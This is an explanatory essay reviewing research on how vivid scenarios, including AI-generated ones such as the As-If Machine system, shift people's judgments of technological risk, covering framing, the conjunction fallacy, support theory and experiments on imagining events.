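# Do vivid AI-generated future scenarios distort judgments about technological risk?

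## Scenarios, perceived risk and what counts as distortion

A scenario describes a course of events that might happen, without claiming that it will. Armed forces, companies and governments have planned with scenarios for more than half a century. For most of that time, a writer needed days to produce a detailed scenario, and filming one required a crew. Generative AI, meaning models that produce text, pictures or video on request, has cut the work to minutes and can tailor a story to the reader's life. The question is whether these scenarios lead people to see the risks of technology, especially those of AI itself, as greater or smaller than the evidence warrants.

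Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, show that personal scenarios now take little effort to create. Their system asks participants for some facts about their circumstances. One AI agent writes how an event, such as an attack on satellites, might begin in the participant's life. A second predicts the consequences, a third arranges them into a plot, and a fourth suggests short continuations while the participant writes the story. All four run on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and the writing takes six or seven minutes. Researchers can switch to a different future by editing one plain-text file. Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that anyone running such a system could make an invented risk feel personally relevant as easily as a real one.

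A generated scenario is one for which an AI model made some or all of the text, pictures or video. Its vividness is how concrete, emotionally engaging and easy to picture it is, which depends partly on the medium. Text can spell out causes and conditions ("if the backup also fails") and leaves the reader to picture the events. A picture shows a single moment, without the steps that led to it or how unlikely they were. Video adds sequence and motion, and viewers can mistake it for a recording of something that happened. In an interactive simulation such as the As-If Machine, the person supplies part of the story. Its participants accepted only 4,068 of the 23,496 continuations they received. The system contributed mostly setting and physical detail, while the participants contributed the first-person perspective and the emotion.

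### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast is a statement of how likely an event is, or when it will happen. The terminology guide *Anticipating the Future* (2025) describes it as a quantitative estimate based on past and current data. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, looked for common ground among more than 400 full and partial definitions from the literature on scenario planning. In their synthesis, a scenario is a possible and plausible story about the future and the outside forces at work in it, and planners prepare it as one of a set of meaningful alternatives.

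Scenarios can easily lose that last property. A planner who writes four scenarios isn't claiming that any one of them is probable, and according to OTexts' *Scenario forecasting*, part of an online forecasting textbook, each may have a low probability. But when a video of one scenario circulates on its own, viewers don't see the other three.

However, someone who spends money on an unlikely scenario has not necessarily misjudged the risk. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for RAND, that defence planners prepare for contingencies without waiting for agreement on their odds. The planners pick cases that are plausible, consequential and demanding.

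### What studies measure

Perceived risk is a person's judgment of how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, or how much it worries them. These can change independently. A person who learns that a satellite attack would stop card payments may raise their estimate of the damage without thinking an attack is any more likely. Worry can rise even when both estimates stay the same. Researchers also measure support for a policy and psychological closeness, which is how near and relevant to one's own life an event feels.

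A question about how likely a risk is can refer to a failure or to its consequence. In the survey *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), some participants read about a use of generative AI, named something that could go wrong, and rated how likely it was. They then supposed that it had happened, named a consequence, and rated how likely that consequence would then be. A single question about "the risk" would blur these two judgments, which can differ because a failure can be common while its serious consequence is rare.

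The As-If Machine experiments are the clearest case of closeness and policy support changing by different amounts. Ashkinaze and colleagues ran one experiment on cuts to US science funding (1,007 people) and one on satellite cybersecurity (894 people). Both compared people who wrote with the system to people who read an expert-written story on the same topic. Closeness rose by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second, where a standard deviation measures the spread of people's answers. Support for the related policy rose by 0.16 and 0.54. Compared with a control group that used the system to write about an unrelated subject, support for science funding rose by 0.10, too little to distinguish from zero.

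The researchers suspect that opinions on science funding were already more settled, noting that it had received about 30 times as much news coverage over the preceding two years. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the second experiment also used a longer and different set of policy questions. The main outcomes in both experiments were ratings such as how clearly participants could imagine effects on themselves, and none measured how likely they thought the risks were. The results therefore show that the risks came to feel closer, but not whether participants thought they were more likely.

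Sarma and colleagues observe that two decision-makers who accept the same forecast may still choose differently because their values, constraints and tolerance for risk differ. A rise in support for regulation after a frightening film is thus weak evidence that viewers overestimate the probability of harm.

### Three tests of distortion

Inflation is a rise in perceived risk that the information in a depiction does not justify, and deflation is an unjustified fall. Applying these terms requires a standard for what is justified. Three standards are available, but each is incomplete.

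Coherence requires a person's probabilities to follow the rules of probability. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that a satellite attack will halt card payments within ten years, but a 20% chance that card payments will halt for any reason in that period. These estimates are incoherent because the second event includes the first, and this can be checked without waiting ten years. However, a person can be coherent and still badly wrong. A 90% chance of a halt and a 10% chance of no halt are coherent estimates, whatever the true state of the payment system.

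Accuracy is agreement with what happens, which Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) call correspondence in *How generalizable is good judgment*. One event rarely shows whether a forecast was accurate, because something with a 20% chance does sometimes happen. Testing accuracy requires many forecasts with known outcomes, to check whether events rated at 20% happened about one time in five. No such record exists yet for advanced AI, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. We therefore have no known true figure against which to check a claim that some scenario has pushed the public's estimate of AI catastrophe too high.

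Coherence can only partly stand in for accuracy. Most studies that Mellers and colleagues review found a weak link between the two, but several research teams improved the accuracy of a group's combined forecast by more than 30% over a simple average by giving more weight to forecasters with coherent answers. Incoherent answers are therefore a warning sign, but coherence alone gives little assurance that a forecast is accurate.

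Invariance requires that a judgment stay the same when only the presentation changes. Tversky and Kahneman's *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986) describes an experiment on lung cancer treatments in which people violated this requirement. Some respondents read that of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through the post-operative period, while all 100 live through radiation therapy. Others read the same outcomes as deaths, 10 of 100 for surgery and none for radiation. Both groups also received matching figures for one year and five years. Radiation was preferred by 18% of those given survival figures and 44% of those given mortality figures, and experienced physicians were as susceptible as patients.

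Invariance is the most useful of the three for generated scenarios because an experimenter can test it today by giving two groups the same facts, one as a list and one as a film, and comparing their estimates. But the comparison is fair only if the facts really are the same. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, argue that a speaker's choice of wording often carries extra information. People tend to call a cup "half empty" when it used to be full, so a listener who infers from the phrase that it was full has reasoned well. A doctor who speaks of survival rather than mortality may likewise be hinting that the treatment compares well with others.

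The same holds for depictions. If a ministry makes a film about one hazard and lists another in a table, viewers can reasonably infer that officials take the filmed one more seriously. That inference should weaken as films become easier to make, since a video made in ten minutes is little evidence of how seriously anyone took its subject. Viewers who still see it as a sign of effort and concern will overreact, for a reason that did not apply a decade ago.

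McKenzie and colleagues raise a second objection, which concerns choices more than probabilities. The invariance principle assumes that people have complete preferences. Someone who has never decided how much the state should spend on satellite security has no fixed answer for a story to change, so if they answer differently after two different presentations, neither answer is necessarily a mistake. Shifts in policy support are therefore harder to call distortion than shifts in judged probability.

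### When a scenario may rightly change a belief

Some scenarios teach people how they depend on a technology. About a third of the favourable comments on the satellite version of the As-If Machine were about dependencies that participants had not noticed, such as the reliance of card and phone payments on satellites. One participant wrote about realising, while narrating an imagined evening, "that a lot of what I use works on these systems."

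Philosophers call this growth in awareness, and it is hard to fit into the standard theory of learning. Bayesian rules describe how to revise a probability after learning that a proposition one had already considered is true. They don't cover possibilities that had never come to mind. One proposal, Reverse Bayesianism, is that a new possibility should leave the ratios between the old probabilities unchanged. If German was twice as likely as French before, it should stay twice as likely afterwards.

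Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, reject this as a general rule. In one of their counterexamples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning your surprise party. You had not thought of that, and the affair now seems less likely relative to an innocent friendship. In another, you wonder whether tonight's film is a thriller or a comedy, then realise that its language could be easy or difficult. The cinema's owner has simple tastes, so easy language is more likely. You associate easy language with thrillers, so you now think the film is more likely to be a thriller. You have learned no new facts about the film, but the new distinction lets you use what you already knew. There is still no agreed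 replacement for the rule. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, proposes treating the change in what a person is aware of as a separate stage, before any change in probabilities.

So a scenario can rightly raise or lower a probability without any new data, provided it brings to light a real possibility or connection. An AI model can describe a false connection as fluently as a true one. For example, the As-If Machine's suggestions for one participant included a call to an aunt who had died. The change in judgment should also match what the person learned. Learning that payments depend on satellites is a reason to expect more damage from an attack and to think a payment failure somewhat likelier, because it reveals another way for payments to fail. It is not a reason to think that attackers are more numerous or more skilled. Invariance provides a practical check. If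 one plain sentence about the dependency would have changed the person's judgment just as much, the change reflects something they learned from the story. Any change beyond that needs another justification.

### Path and category

A path is one specific chain of events. A category is the whole class of outcomes to which it belongs. Take as the category "card payments fail across a country for more than a day within the next ten years", and as the path a satellite attack with five steps. An attacker gets into an operator's control system, stays unnoticed long enough to act, and corrupts the time signal on which payment networks rely. The networks' backup clocks then fail to take over, and repairs last more than a day. Let each step have a 70% chance, given that all the earlier ones have happened. (The numbers are invented.)

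The probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). If each of five steps has a 70% chance of happening given the steps before it, the probability that all the steps so far have happened falls from 70% to 49%, 34%, 24% and finally about 17%. Adding a detail to a story cannot raise its probability, yet a detailed story often feels more believable than a bare one. Judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy, which psychologists have studied in many experiments.

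Now suppose that closer study lowers the probability of each step to about 46%, which gives the satellite path a probability of 2%. Suppose also that nine other paths, including a botched software update, a fire at a data centre and a long power cut, lead to the same outcome with a probability of 2% each. If the analyst counts every failure under its first cause, no two paths overlap, so the probabilities add up to 20% for the category.

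Someone who has just watched a good film of the satellite path can misjudge the category in two ways. They may judge the whole category to be as likely as the path felt. If each step in the film seemed about 70% likely, they may put the failure of card payments at something like 70%, when the probabilities of all its paths add up to 20%. Absorption in a story, which researchers call narrative transportation, makes this error easier because it tends to reduce arguing against the story. Availability, the habit of judging an event likelier because examples of it come easily to mind, also makes it easier. But availability can lead to an underestimate too, because the nine paths that nobody filmed are harder to recall, and a viewer who thinks only of satellites may put the category at 2%.

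The opposite error is to dismiss the whole category because one path has been ruled out. Suppose an engineer proves that the satellite attack cannot work. The other nine paths held 18 of the remaining 98 percentage points, so the total risk falls only from 20% to about 18.4%. Detailed scenarios invite this mistake because they give readers more details to dispute. In the science-funding experiment, the story centered on a 14-month wait for a specialist, and some participants rejected the figure as unrealistic. They may have been right, but a five-month wait would still be a harm. Similarly, readers may be right that one month is implausible in a narrative with dated events, such as AI 2027, a 2025 account of rapid AI progress, but the broader risk could remain.

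The exception is when all ten paths depend on the same step, because refuting that step rules out the whole category. For example, if every path required the backup clocks to fail, proof that they always work would rule out all ten. A critic of a scenario therefore has to show whether the other paths also need the refuted step, and a defender who argues that "there are many other ways" has to show that those ways do not need it.

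Multiplying the probabilities can itself mislead. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls one misuse of it the Multiple-Stage Fallacy. In his example, the statistician Nate Silver in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each 50%, and arrived at about 2%. Once Trump had passed four, the same method implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while his chance on prediction markets was 74%. Yudkowsky argues that people don't adjust the later probabilities enough for success in the earlier stages. If Trump has won four stages, he is stronger than the forecaster had assumed. Yudkowsky adds that people forget alternative routes and favour middling probabilities, so a longer list drives any total towards zero, with ten steps at 70% each giving less than 3%.

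Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of later revival) Yudkowsky had also criticised, replied that his figures were conditional. He said he had left out other routes on purpose because he thought one path far likelier than the rest. A participant in a large forecasting tournament recalled that its best forecasters broke questions into stages "all the time". The defence seems right but limited, since the arithmetic is sound and the problem is the inputs people choose.

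Adding probabilities has the opposite weakness. The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* explains that slight overestimates of many separate paths add up to a large overestimate of the category. Few people could justify putting the chance of a fire at a data centre at 2% rather than 3%, but the same difference on each of ten paths raises the category's total from 20% to 30%.

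## How imagining an event changes its judged probability

Someone who has just watched a film of a satellite attack judges its probability by picturing the attack and noticing how believable it feels, not by multiplying five conditional probabilities. Psychologists have studied this process since the 1970s by asking people to imagine or explain an event and then judge how likely it is. Usually the event comes to seem more likely, but some experiments found no change and a few found that it seemed less likely. Predicting the effect of a generated scenario therefore requires some understanding of how people turn a mental picture into a probability.

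### Ease of imagining

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) introduced the idea that people judge how common something is by how easily they can recall examples. This often works, because common things are usually easier to recall, but other factors affect recall too. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five letters (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place. But words are easier to recall by their first letter, and 105 of the 152 people chose the first position for most of the letters.

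When an event has never happened, people have no past cases to count. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that they instead try to construct stories that lead from the present to the event. The event seems likely if they think of many stories or a single compelling one, and nearly impossible if they think of none. A compelling story may also make it harder to think of others, especially ones that end differently, which would make people neglect paths that nobody has filmed even more.

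The same shortcut can also lower an event's judged probability. Tversky and Kahneman quote a 1962 study of flood plains by Robert Kates, who observed that residents seemed to treat recent floods as an upper limit on the losses worth worrying about. Someone who cannot picture a larger flood does not prepare for one, and a realistic film of such a flood might correct the mistake.

The evidence for this part of the theory was thin in 1973. The paper's ten experiments use tasks with right answers, involving words, committees and paths through diagrams. Its discussion of stories about the future is openly speculative. For example, the remark that many readers must have felt an accidental nuclear war to be more likely after seeing a film about one is an appeal to experience, not a test.

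### Treating a possibility as true

Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed the experiments that followed and offered a different account. He found that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true because the task makes them temporarily assume it is. Someone asked to explain how a candidate could win starts by assuming the victory and checks how well the evidence fits. They frame the problem around that outcome, interpret the evidence in light of it and look for information relevant to it. They pay less attention to the alternatives, and some of the added confidence remains after the exercise.

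The two accounts lead to different predictions about generated scenarios. If ease of imagining an event raises its judged probability, a film should raise estimates more than a dry text with the same facts. If temporarily assuming the event has happened raises them, a plain memo that begins "suppose the attack has succeeded" could do so without any pictures. Both processes may operate at once, and few experiments separate them.

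### Spelling out a possibility

A person's estimate also depends on how much of an event the wording spells out. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of a hypothesis H, as against its alternative A, is H's share of the total:

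P(H rather than A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

In an invented example, "card payments fail for more than a day" has a support of 10 for some reader and "card payments keep working" has 90, so the judged probability of failure is 10%. The same failure is then described as "card payments fail because of a satellite attack, a botched software update, a long power cut or anything else". The list reminds the reader of causes they had overlooked and makes the others more prominent. If support for failure rises to 20, its judged probability becomes 20/110, or about 18%, although the event has not changed.

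Spelling out the alternative lowers the judged probability of failure. If the reader also learns how backup clocks, duplicate data centres and repair crews would keep payments running, support for the alternative might rise from 90 to 140, and the judged probability would fall to 20/160, or 12.5%. A film about a payment failure usually shows only the failure in detail.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory by giving 59 hospital doctors at Stanford the case of a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain. Half of the doctors divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. Doctors with the short list gave 50% to "none of the above". Those with the long list gave 69% to the same possibilities, which their list split into the three extra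 diagnoses and "none of the above". The average for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

In another test, 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University read about a 67-year-old man with a heart attack. Each judged the probability of one of four outcomes, ranging from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. Exactly one of the four must occur, so the averages should have added up to 100%, but they were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, a total of 164%. When 149 medical students each judged one of two outcomes, survival or death in hospital, the averages added up to 99%. The excess appeared only when the question left several alternatives unnamed, which suggests that people don't simply overrate whatever outcome a researcher asks about.

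The Tel Aviv physicians' estimates totaled 164% even though they knew that colleagues were judging the other outcomes. This is some evidence against the objection that a doctor might reasonably take a question about one outcome as a hint. Wording also affected decisions. For a woman with fever and headache, 32% of medical students recommended a head scan when the notes listed five possible diagnoses, compared with 20% when the notes listed only sinusitis.

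Spelling out a possibility can make it seem less likely, which support theory does not allow. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, questioned 162 first-year students in England and the United States. One item described an eight-year-old girl who loves her stuffed animals and asked how likely it was that she hates some types of pets. A second version added a fitting example, asking whether she hates "tarantulas or some other types of pets", and a third used an ill-fitting one, horses, which she is unlikely to hate. Across the items, the average judged probability was 56.2% for the plain wording, 57.3% with a fitting example and 44.6% with an ill-fitting one. Examples had no effect when students memorised them beforehand instead of reading them in the question.

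Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found another problem with support theory. The theory requires the estimates for an event and its opposite to add up to 100%, but in their experiments the totals were sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

None of these participants judged a technological risk. If the pet result applies to such risks, though, a far-fetched story offered as an example of an AI catastrophe could lower people's estimate of how likely AI catastrophes are overall, because they would judge the category partly by that example.

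### Stories that seem likelier than their endings

The best-known example of the conjunction fallacy comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and most ranked "bank teller and active feminist" as more probable than "bank teller".

Their test on forecasts was closer to how scenarios are used. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, mostly professional analysts, many of whom used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very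 high answers, were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. Similarly, the estimate for a 30% drop in American oil consumption was 0.22% on its own and 0.36% with a dramatic price rise added. A group of 245 Canadian students estimated the probability of a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America at 2.2%, but that of a flood of the same size caused by a Californian earthquake at 3.1%.

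None of these forecasters contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version. The mention of an invasion may also have reminded the second group of a real route to a diplomatic break that the first group had overlooked, which would make the first group's 0.14% the worse estimate. The experiment doesn't establish whether the short version led forecasters to underestimate the risk or the detailed one led them to overestimate it. It does show that one added clause can more than triple professionals' estimates.

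The defence fails when the same person judges both events. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second group is part of the first, yet 65% of the students gave it a higher figure. The link between age and heart attacks seems to cause this error. In a related question, 58% of 115 students thought that a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and to have had a heart attack than simply to have had one. When the question instead paired one man's heart attack with a different man's age, the error rate fell to 29%.

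In Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, people sense how strongly a cause leads to its effect, and this impression raises their estimate of the probability that both occur. Adding a plausible cause can therefore make an event seem more likely. When students judged a businessman under police investigation, only 23% ranked "killed one of his employees" as likelier than his being a drug addict, but 50% did so when the sentence added that he wanted to stop the employee talking to the police. A motive tended to have this effect when it explained the event well, seemed fairly likely in itself, and was one that people would not have thought of unprompted. A language model can suggest dozens of such causes in a minute.

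The researchers still saw uses for scenarios, such as stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but they warned against using them as the main way to judge probability. One reason is that a story works well for an outcome that needs a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, but poorly for the plan's failure, which can happen in many ways, each of them unlikely. People can therefore underestimate the chance of failure even when success and failure are equally probable.

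Small changes to the question reduce the error. When the students first estimated how many of the men were over 55, the error rate fell from 65% to 31%. When the question referred to 100 men and asked "how many", it fell to 25%. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer uses such results to argue that many supposed biases disappear when people reason about frequencies instead of the probability of a single case. Collins examines this criticism in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. The criticism is fair up to a point, but a quarter of the students still made the error. A first AI catastrophe also has no group of 100 past cases to count, although a questioner could ask in how many of 100 possible futures it happens.

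### Experiments on imagining

Other researchers left the wording alone and asked people to imagine an event. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) studied 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election. Some imagined Jimmy Carter winning and others imagined Gerald Ford winning. The first group thought Carter more likely to win than the second group did. Since both groups imagined a winner, the difference does not show whether one candidate's judged chances rose, the other's fell, or both.

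Carroll also tested why imagining an event makes it seem more likely. Earlier studies had suggested that explaining an event has this effect because people build causal connections to it, so he asked some students to explain the imagined victory as well. Their predictions did not differ from those of students who had only imagined it, which favours availability as the explanation. However, dividing the 97 participants by candidate and task left about two dozen in each group, too few to detect a modest extra effect of explaining.

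In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the reigning college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups predicted similar win-loss records. Imagining an outcome can therefore affect one measure of expectation but not another, closely related one.

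In Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982), participants who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them, according to the summary by Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*. In another task, homeowners either imagined enjoying the benefits of cable television or received an information packet. Thomas, Hannula and Loftus (2007), in *How Self-Relevant Imagination Affects Memory for Behaviour*, report that those who had imagined the benefits were more likely to request a free week's trial and, later, to subscribe. This is stronger evidence of a real effect than a rating on a scale, because people rarely buy a subscription to please a researcher. But imagining the benefits may have made the homeowners want the service more without changing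 their probability estimates.

Sherman and colleagues then tested what happens when people struggle to imagine an event. They described an invented disease, with symptoms that were easy to picture for some participants and hard for others. Some people only read the description, while others imagined having the symptoms. Imagining easy symptoms made the disease seem more likely than reading about them did, while trying to imagine hard ones made it seem less likely. Participants apparently took their difficulty imagining the symptoms as a sign that they would not catch the disease.

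A later experiment with undergraduates repeated the design and again found that imagining changed how vulnerable people felt to the invented disease. The researchers also attributed the symptoms to AIDS, and in that case the result depended on gender. Men felt more vulnerable after imagining the symptoms than after reading about them, while women already felt more vulnerable after reading.

Of the older findings, the one about hard-to-imagine symptoms matters most for generated scenarios. Some risks of AI, such as a slow loss of human control over many small decisions, are difficult to picture, and people who try and fail may underestimate them. When a model writes the story for them, it removes that difficulty, and their estimate may rise. The rise could correct an underestimate or produce an overestimate, depending on how large the risk really is.

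Readers may also meet the same scenario many times. Szpunar and Schacter (2013) studied repetition in *Get Real* with 30 Boston University students. Each student listed 110 familiar people, 110 places and 110 objects. The researchers combined these at random into sets such as a friend, a stadium and a phone. Students spent 12.5 seconds imagining a positive, negative or neutral encounter for each of 90 sets. The next day, they imagined half of the events three more times. After a ten-minute break, they imagined all 90 once and rated the plausibility of each from 1 to 5.

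Plausibility ratings for negative events rose from 2.27 after one round that day to 2.77 after four. Ratings for positive events rose from 2.47 to 2.81. The rise for neutral events, from 2.66 to 2.79, was small enough to be due to chance. Students whose plausibility ratings rose most also tended to report larger increases in ease, detail and emotional arousal. The correlation was strongest for arousal (0.59, against 0.42 for ease and 0.38 for detail). The researchers stress that these correlations do not establish which factor caused the rise.

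Students first rated emotional events as less plausible than neutral ones, but four rounds of imagining the events closed the gap. They had some reason for their initial doubts, since 15 of them estimated that 18% of their daily experiences over the next five years would be negative and 44% would be neutral. Repeated imagining gave them no new information, which makes this one of the cleaner demonstrations of inflation. The researchers measured plausibility instead of likelihood, though, because they feared that likelihood estimates for such odd events would all be near zero. The brain-imaging study *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events* found a similar rise, from 2.60 to 2.93, in 22 people.

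Repetition has the opposite effect on imagined changes to the past. De Brigard, Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Coming to Grips With the Past*, had students recall real events and imagine them turning out differently, such as a rejected credit card being accepted. The 30 students analysed rated events imagined four times as less plausible than events imagined once (2.59 against 2.89 for happier versions, 2.86 against 3.02 for worse ones). Repetition still made the events easier to imagine and more detailed, so neither ease nor detail is enough to make an event seem likelier.

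De Brigard and colleagues suggest that each time people imagined an alternative to a past event, its difference from the real event became more obvious, whereas a future event has no real version for comparison. Readers who return to a scenario with dates after the first ones have passed can compare it with what happened, and they may find the rest less plausible than they did at first.

### Students, personal events and short delays

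Most of this evidence comes from undergraduates, except for the studies of physicians, forecasters in Istanbul and homeowners. The three experiments on repetition and plausibility each had 30 participants or fewer. In the imagination experiments, the event was usually a personal one, such as winning a prize, falling ill or meeting a friend. People can judge such events against years of experience, but they have no experience of an AI system escaping human control. That could make them less resistant to a vivid story, or give them less reason to think it concerns them. Participants also imagined the events themselves, whereas viewers of a generated film are shown them.

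Preregistered replications of the 1978, 1982 and 1985 experiments are hard to find. Support comes from related studies, such as *Forming attitudes via neural activity supporting affective episodic simulations*, in which participants repeatedly imagined meeting people they liked or disliked at places they felt neutral about. Their feelings about the real places shifted accordingly, both in a first study of 18 people and in a preregistered replication with 30. However, these studies tested how much people liked a place, which is a different judgment from how probable they think an event is.

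Rivadulla-Duró (2025), in *The Prima Facie View of Perceptual Imagination*, explains such effects by arguing that associative memory handles mental images much as it handles things people have seen, even when they know they are imagining. One piece of evidence is a phobia treatment in which patients picture harmless encounters with, for example, dogs. Their fear declines, although they have learned nothing new about dogs. This helps people with phobias, but if reassuring pictures of a dangerous technology worked the same way, people would underestimate its risk.

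Researchers usually take their measurements within minutes of the imagining. Thomas and colleagues waited two weeks, though they measured reported habits, not probabilities. They had 27 students imagine replacing their caffeinated soft drinks with something else, in two sessions a week apart. Reported consumption fell from 9.0 to 4.9 drinks a week, while in a comparison group of 21 students, who imagined replacing a cigarette, it went from 8.5 to 8.0. The students who had imagined replacing their drinks also misremembered their original answer of 9.0 as 6.2. Studies of whether a scenario changes people's estimates should therefore record those estimates beforehand, since people may misremember them.

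In a second experiment by the same researchers, reported consumption fell from 11.1 to 5.4 drinks among students who imagined a scenario relevant to themselves, but only from 11.0 to 10.0 among those who imagined one that was not. This is a reason to expect a larger effect from systems such as the As-If Machine, which build the story around the user's own life, than from a film made for a general audience.

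Imagining an event can also make judgments more accurate when it is paired with facts. In a 2021 COVID study by Sinclair, Hakimi and colleagues, combining facts with imagined consequences improved people's perception of the risks (MCAB Lab, *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks*).

### Memories as material for imagining

Bordalo, Burro and colleagues (2025), in *Imagining the Future*, studied a public risk with a much larger sample. In 2020 they asked 4,525 Americans what share of people infected with COVID would die. The average answer was 8.6%, while scientific estimates were about 0.68%. People aged 18 to 30 overestimated their own risk of dying, putting it at 8% on average when it was about 0.01%. Those aged 69 or more underestimated theirs, putting it at 3.6% when it was about 4.7%.

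Estimates of COVID's fatality rate also varied with experiences and guesses that had nothing to do with the disease. People who had been in hospital for another reason in the past year estimated that 11.8% of infected people would die, compared with 7.9% among other respondents. The third of respondents with the highest guesses for the share of Americans with red hair estimated that 12.2% would die, compared with 7.0% for the third with the lowest guesses.

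In the researchers' model, the same process can raise one person's estimate of a new risk and lower another's. When someone is asked about the risk, memories compete for recall, and experiences that resemble the risk or occur often in the person's life tend to come to mind. The person uses these experiences to simulate the event. The more similar they are to it, the easier the simulation and the higher the estimate. An experience can therefore raise the estimate by supplying material for the simulation, but it can also lower the estimate by blocking recall of memories that would have been more useful.

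A simplified version with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off. Suppose a person recalls five experiences when asked about a cyberattack, and their estimate is the average of how strongly each one suggests the event. Four bank outages count 0.3 each and an unrelated memory counts 0, so the estimate is 1.2/5, or 24%. If a vivid memory that counts 0.6 replaces one of the outages, the estimate rises to 30%. If the replacement counts only 0.1, the estimate falls to 20%. Neither memory is evidence against an attack, and the weaker one lowers the estimate only because it replaces a more relevant one.

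On this account, a recent stay in hospital resembles severe COVID closely enough to help people imagine dying of it. Older people have lived through many other troubles, which come to mind instead. The survey cannot prove this, because people recently in hospital differ from others in many ways. Bordalo and colleagues therefore ran a preregistered experiment in which they prompted some participants to recall particular experiences before estimating the risk of a severe cyberattack. Prompts raised estimates more when the recalled experience resembled a cyberattack, even if it came from an unrelated part of life. They also weakened the influence of participants' other experiences.

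The model is about people's own experiences, and it is unclear whether a generated film enters memory in the same way. If it does, a film in which an AI system seizes power should raise estimates for similar events and could lower them for very different AI risks, such as fraud or faulty medical advice. Researchers who measured only estimates of the risk shown in the film would miss any such decrease.

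## Experiments with vivid messages, stories and films

People who imagine an event build the picture from what they already know. A leaflet or film gives them someone else's picture, often made for a purpose, and they can attend to it, ignore it or argue with it. Most AI-generated scenarios will reach people this way. Researchers have compared vivid messages with plain ones since the 1970s, but they have usually measured attitudes and intentions, and much less often how likely people thought an event was.

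### Why vividness was expected to persuade

In 1980, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross argued that vivid information should influence people more than abstract statements do, because people pay more attention to it, think about it more and recall it more easily. The claim about memory had good support. For example, MacInnis and Price (1987) explain in *The Role of Imagery in Information Processing* that the words "tub" and "bug" are easier to remember together for someone who pictures a bug taking a bath.

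People can remember a message without being persuaded by it. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982 and concluded that the effect of vividness was "weak if existent at all".

One explanation discussed by Smith and Shaffer (2000) in *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing* is that the vivid messages in these experiments were hardly more vivid than the plain ones, and most researchers never checked. That could account for experiments with no effect, but not for those in which the vivid message persuaded people significantly less. Another is that vividness helps a message compete for attention, and laboratory participants have nothing else to attend to. Frey and Eagly (1993) tested this by leaving some participants free to listen to a recorded message or not. Among these participants, the vivid version was less persuasive than the plain one.

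Smith and Shaffer suspected that the vivid images had worked against the argument. One of Frey and Eagly's messages was an argument that airlines should not publicise terrorist threats, because publicity gives terrorists what they want. In the vivid version, the terrorists were "foaming martyrs". Someone who pictures a foaming martyr on their own flight will probably want to hear about the threat.

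To test the idea, Smith and Shaffer had 45 students each read one of three versions of a health message. The plain version said that alcohol slows reactions and makes accidents more likely. One vivid version mentioned "bloody, bone-crushing accidents", which fits the argument. The other said that reactions slow "to a snail's pace", which suggests a harmless snail. Students who read the fitting version recalled an average of 6.5 arguments, compared with 4.2 for each of the other two versions. In a second experiment, on airline terrorism, people thought less carefully about the arguments when the message contained vivid but ill-fitting images than when it was plain. An AI-generated scenario could easily have this fault, since a model asked to make a text more dramatic may add striking details unrelated to how the risk arises.

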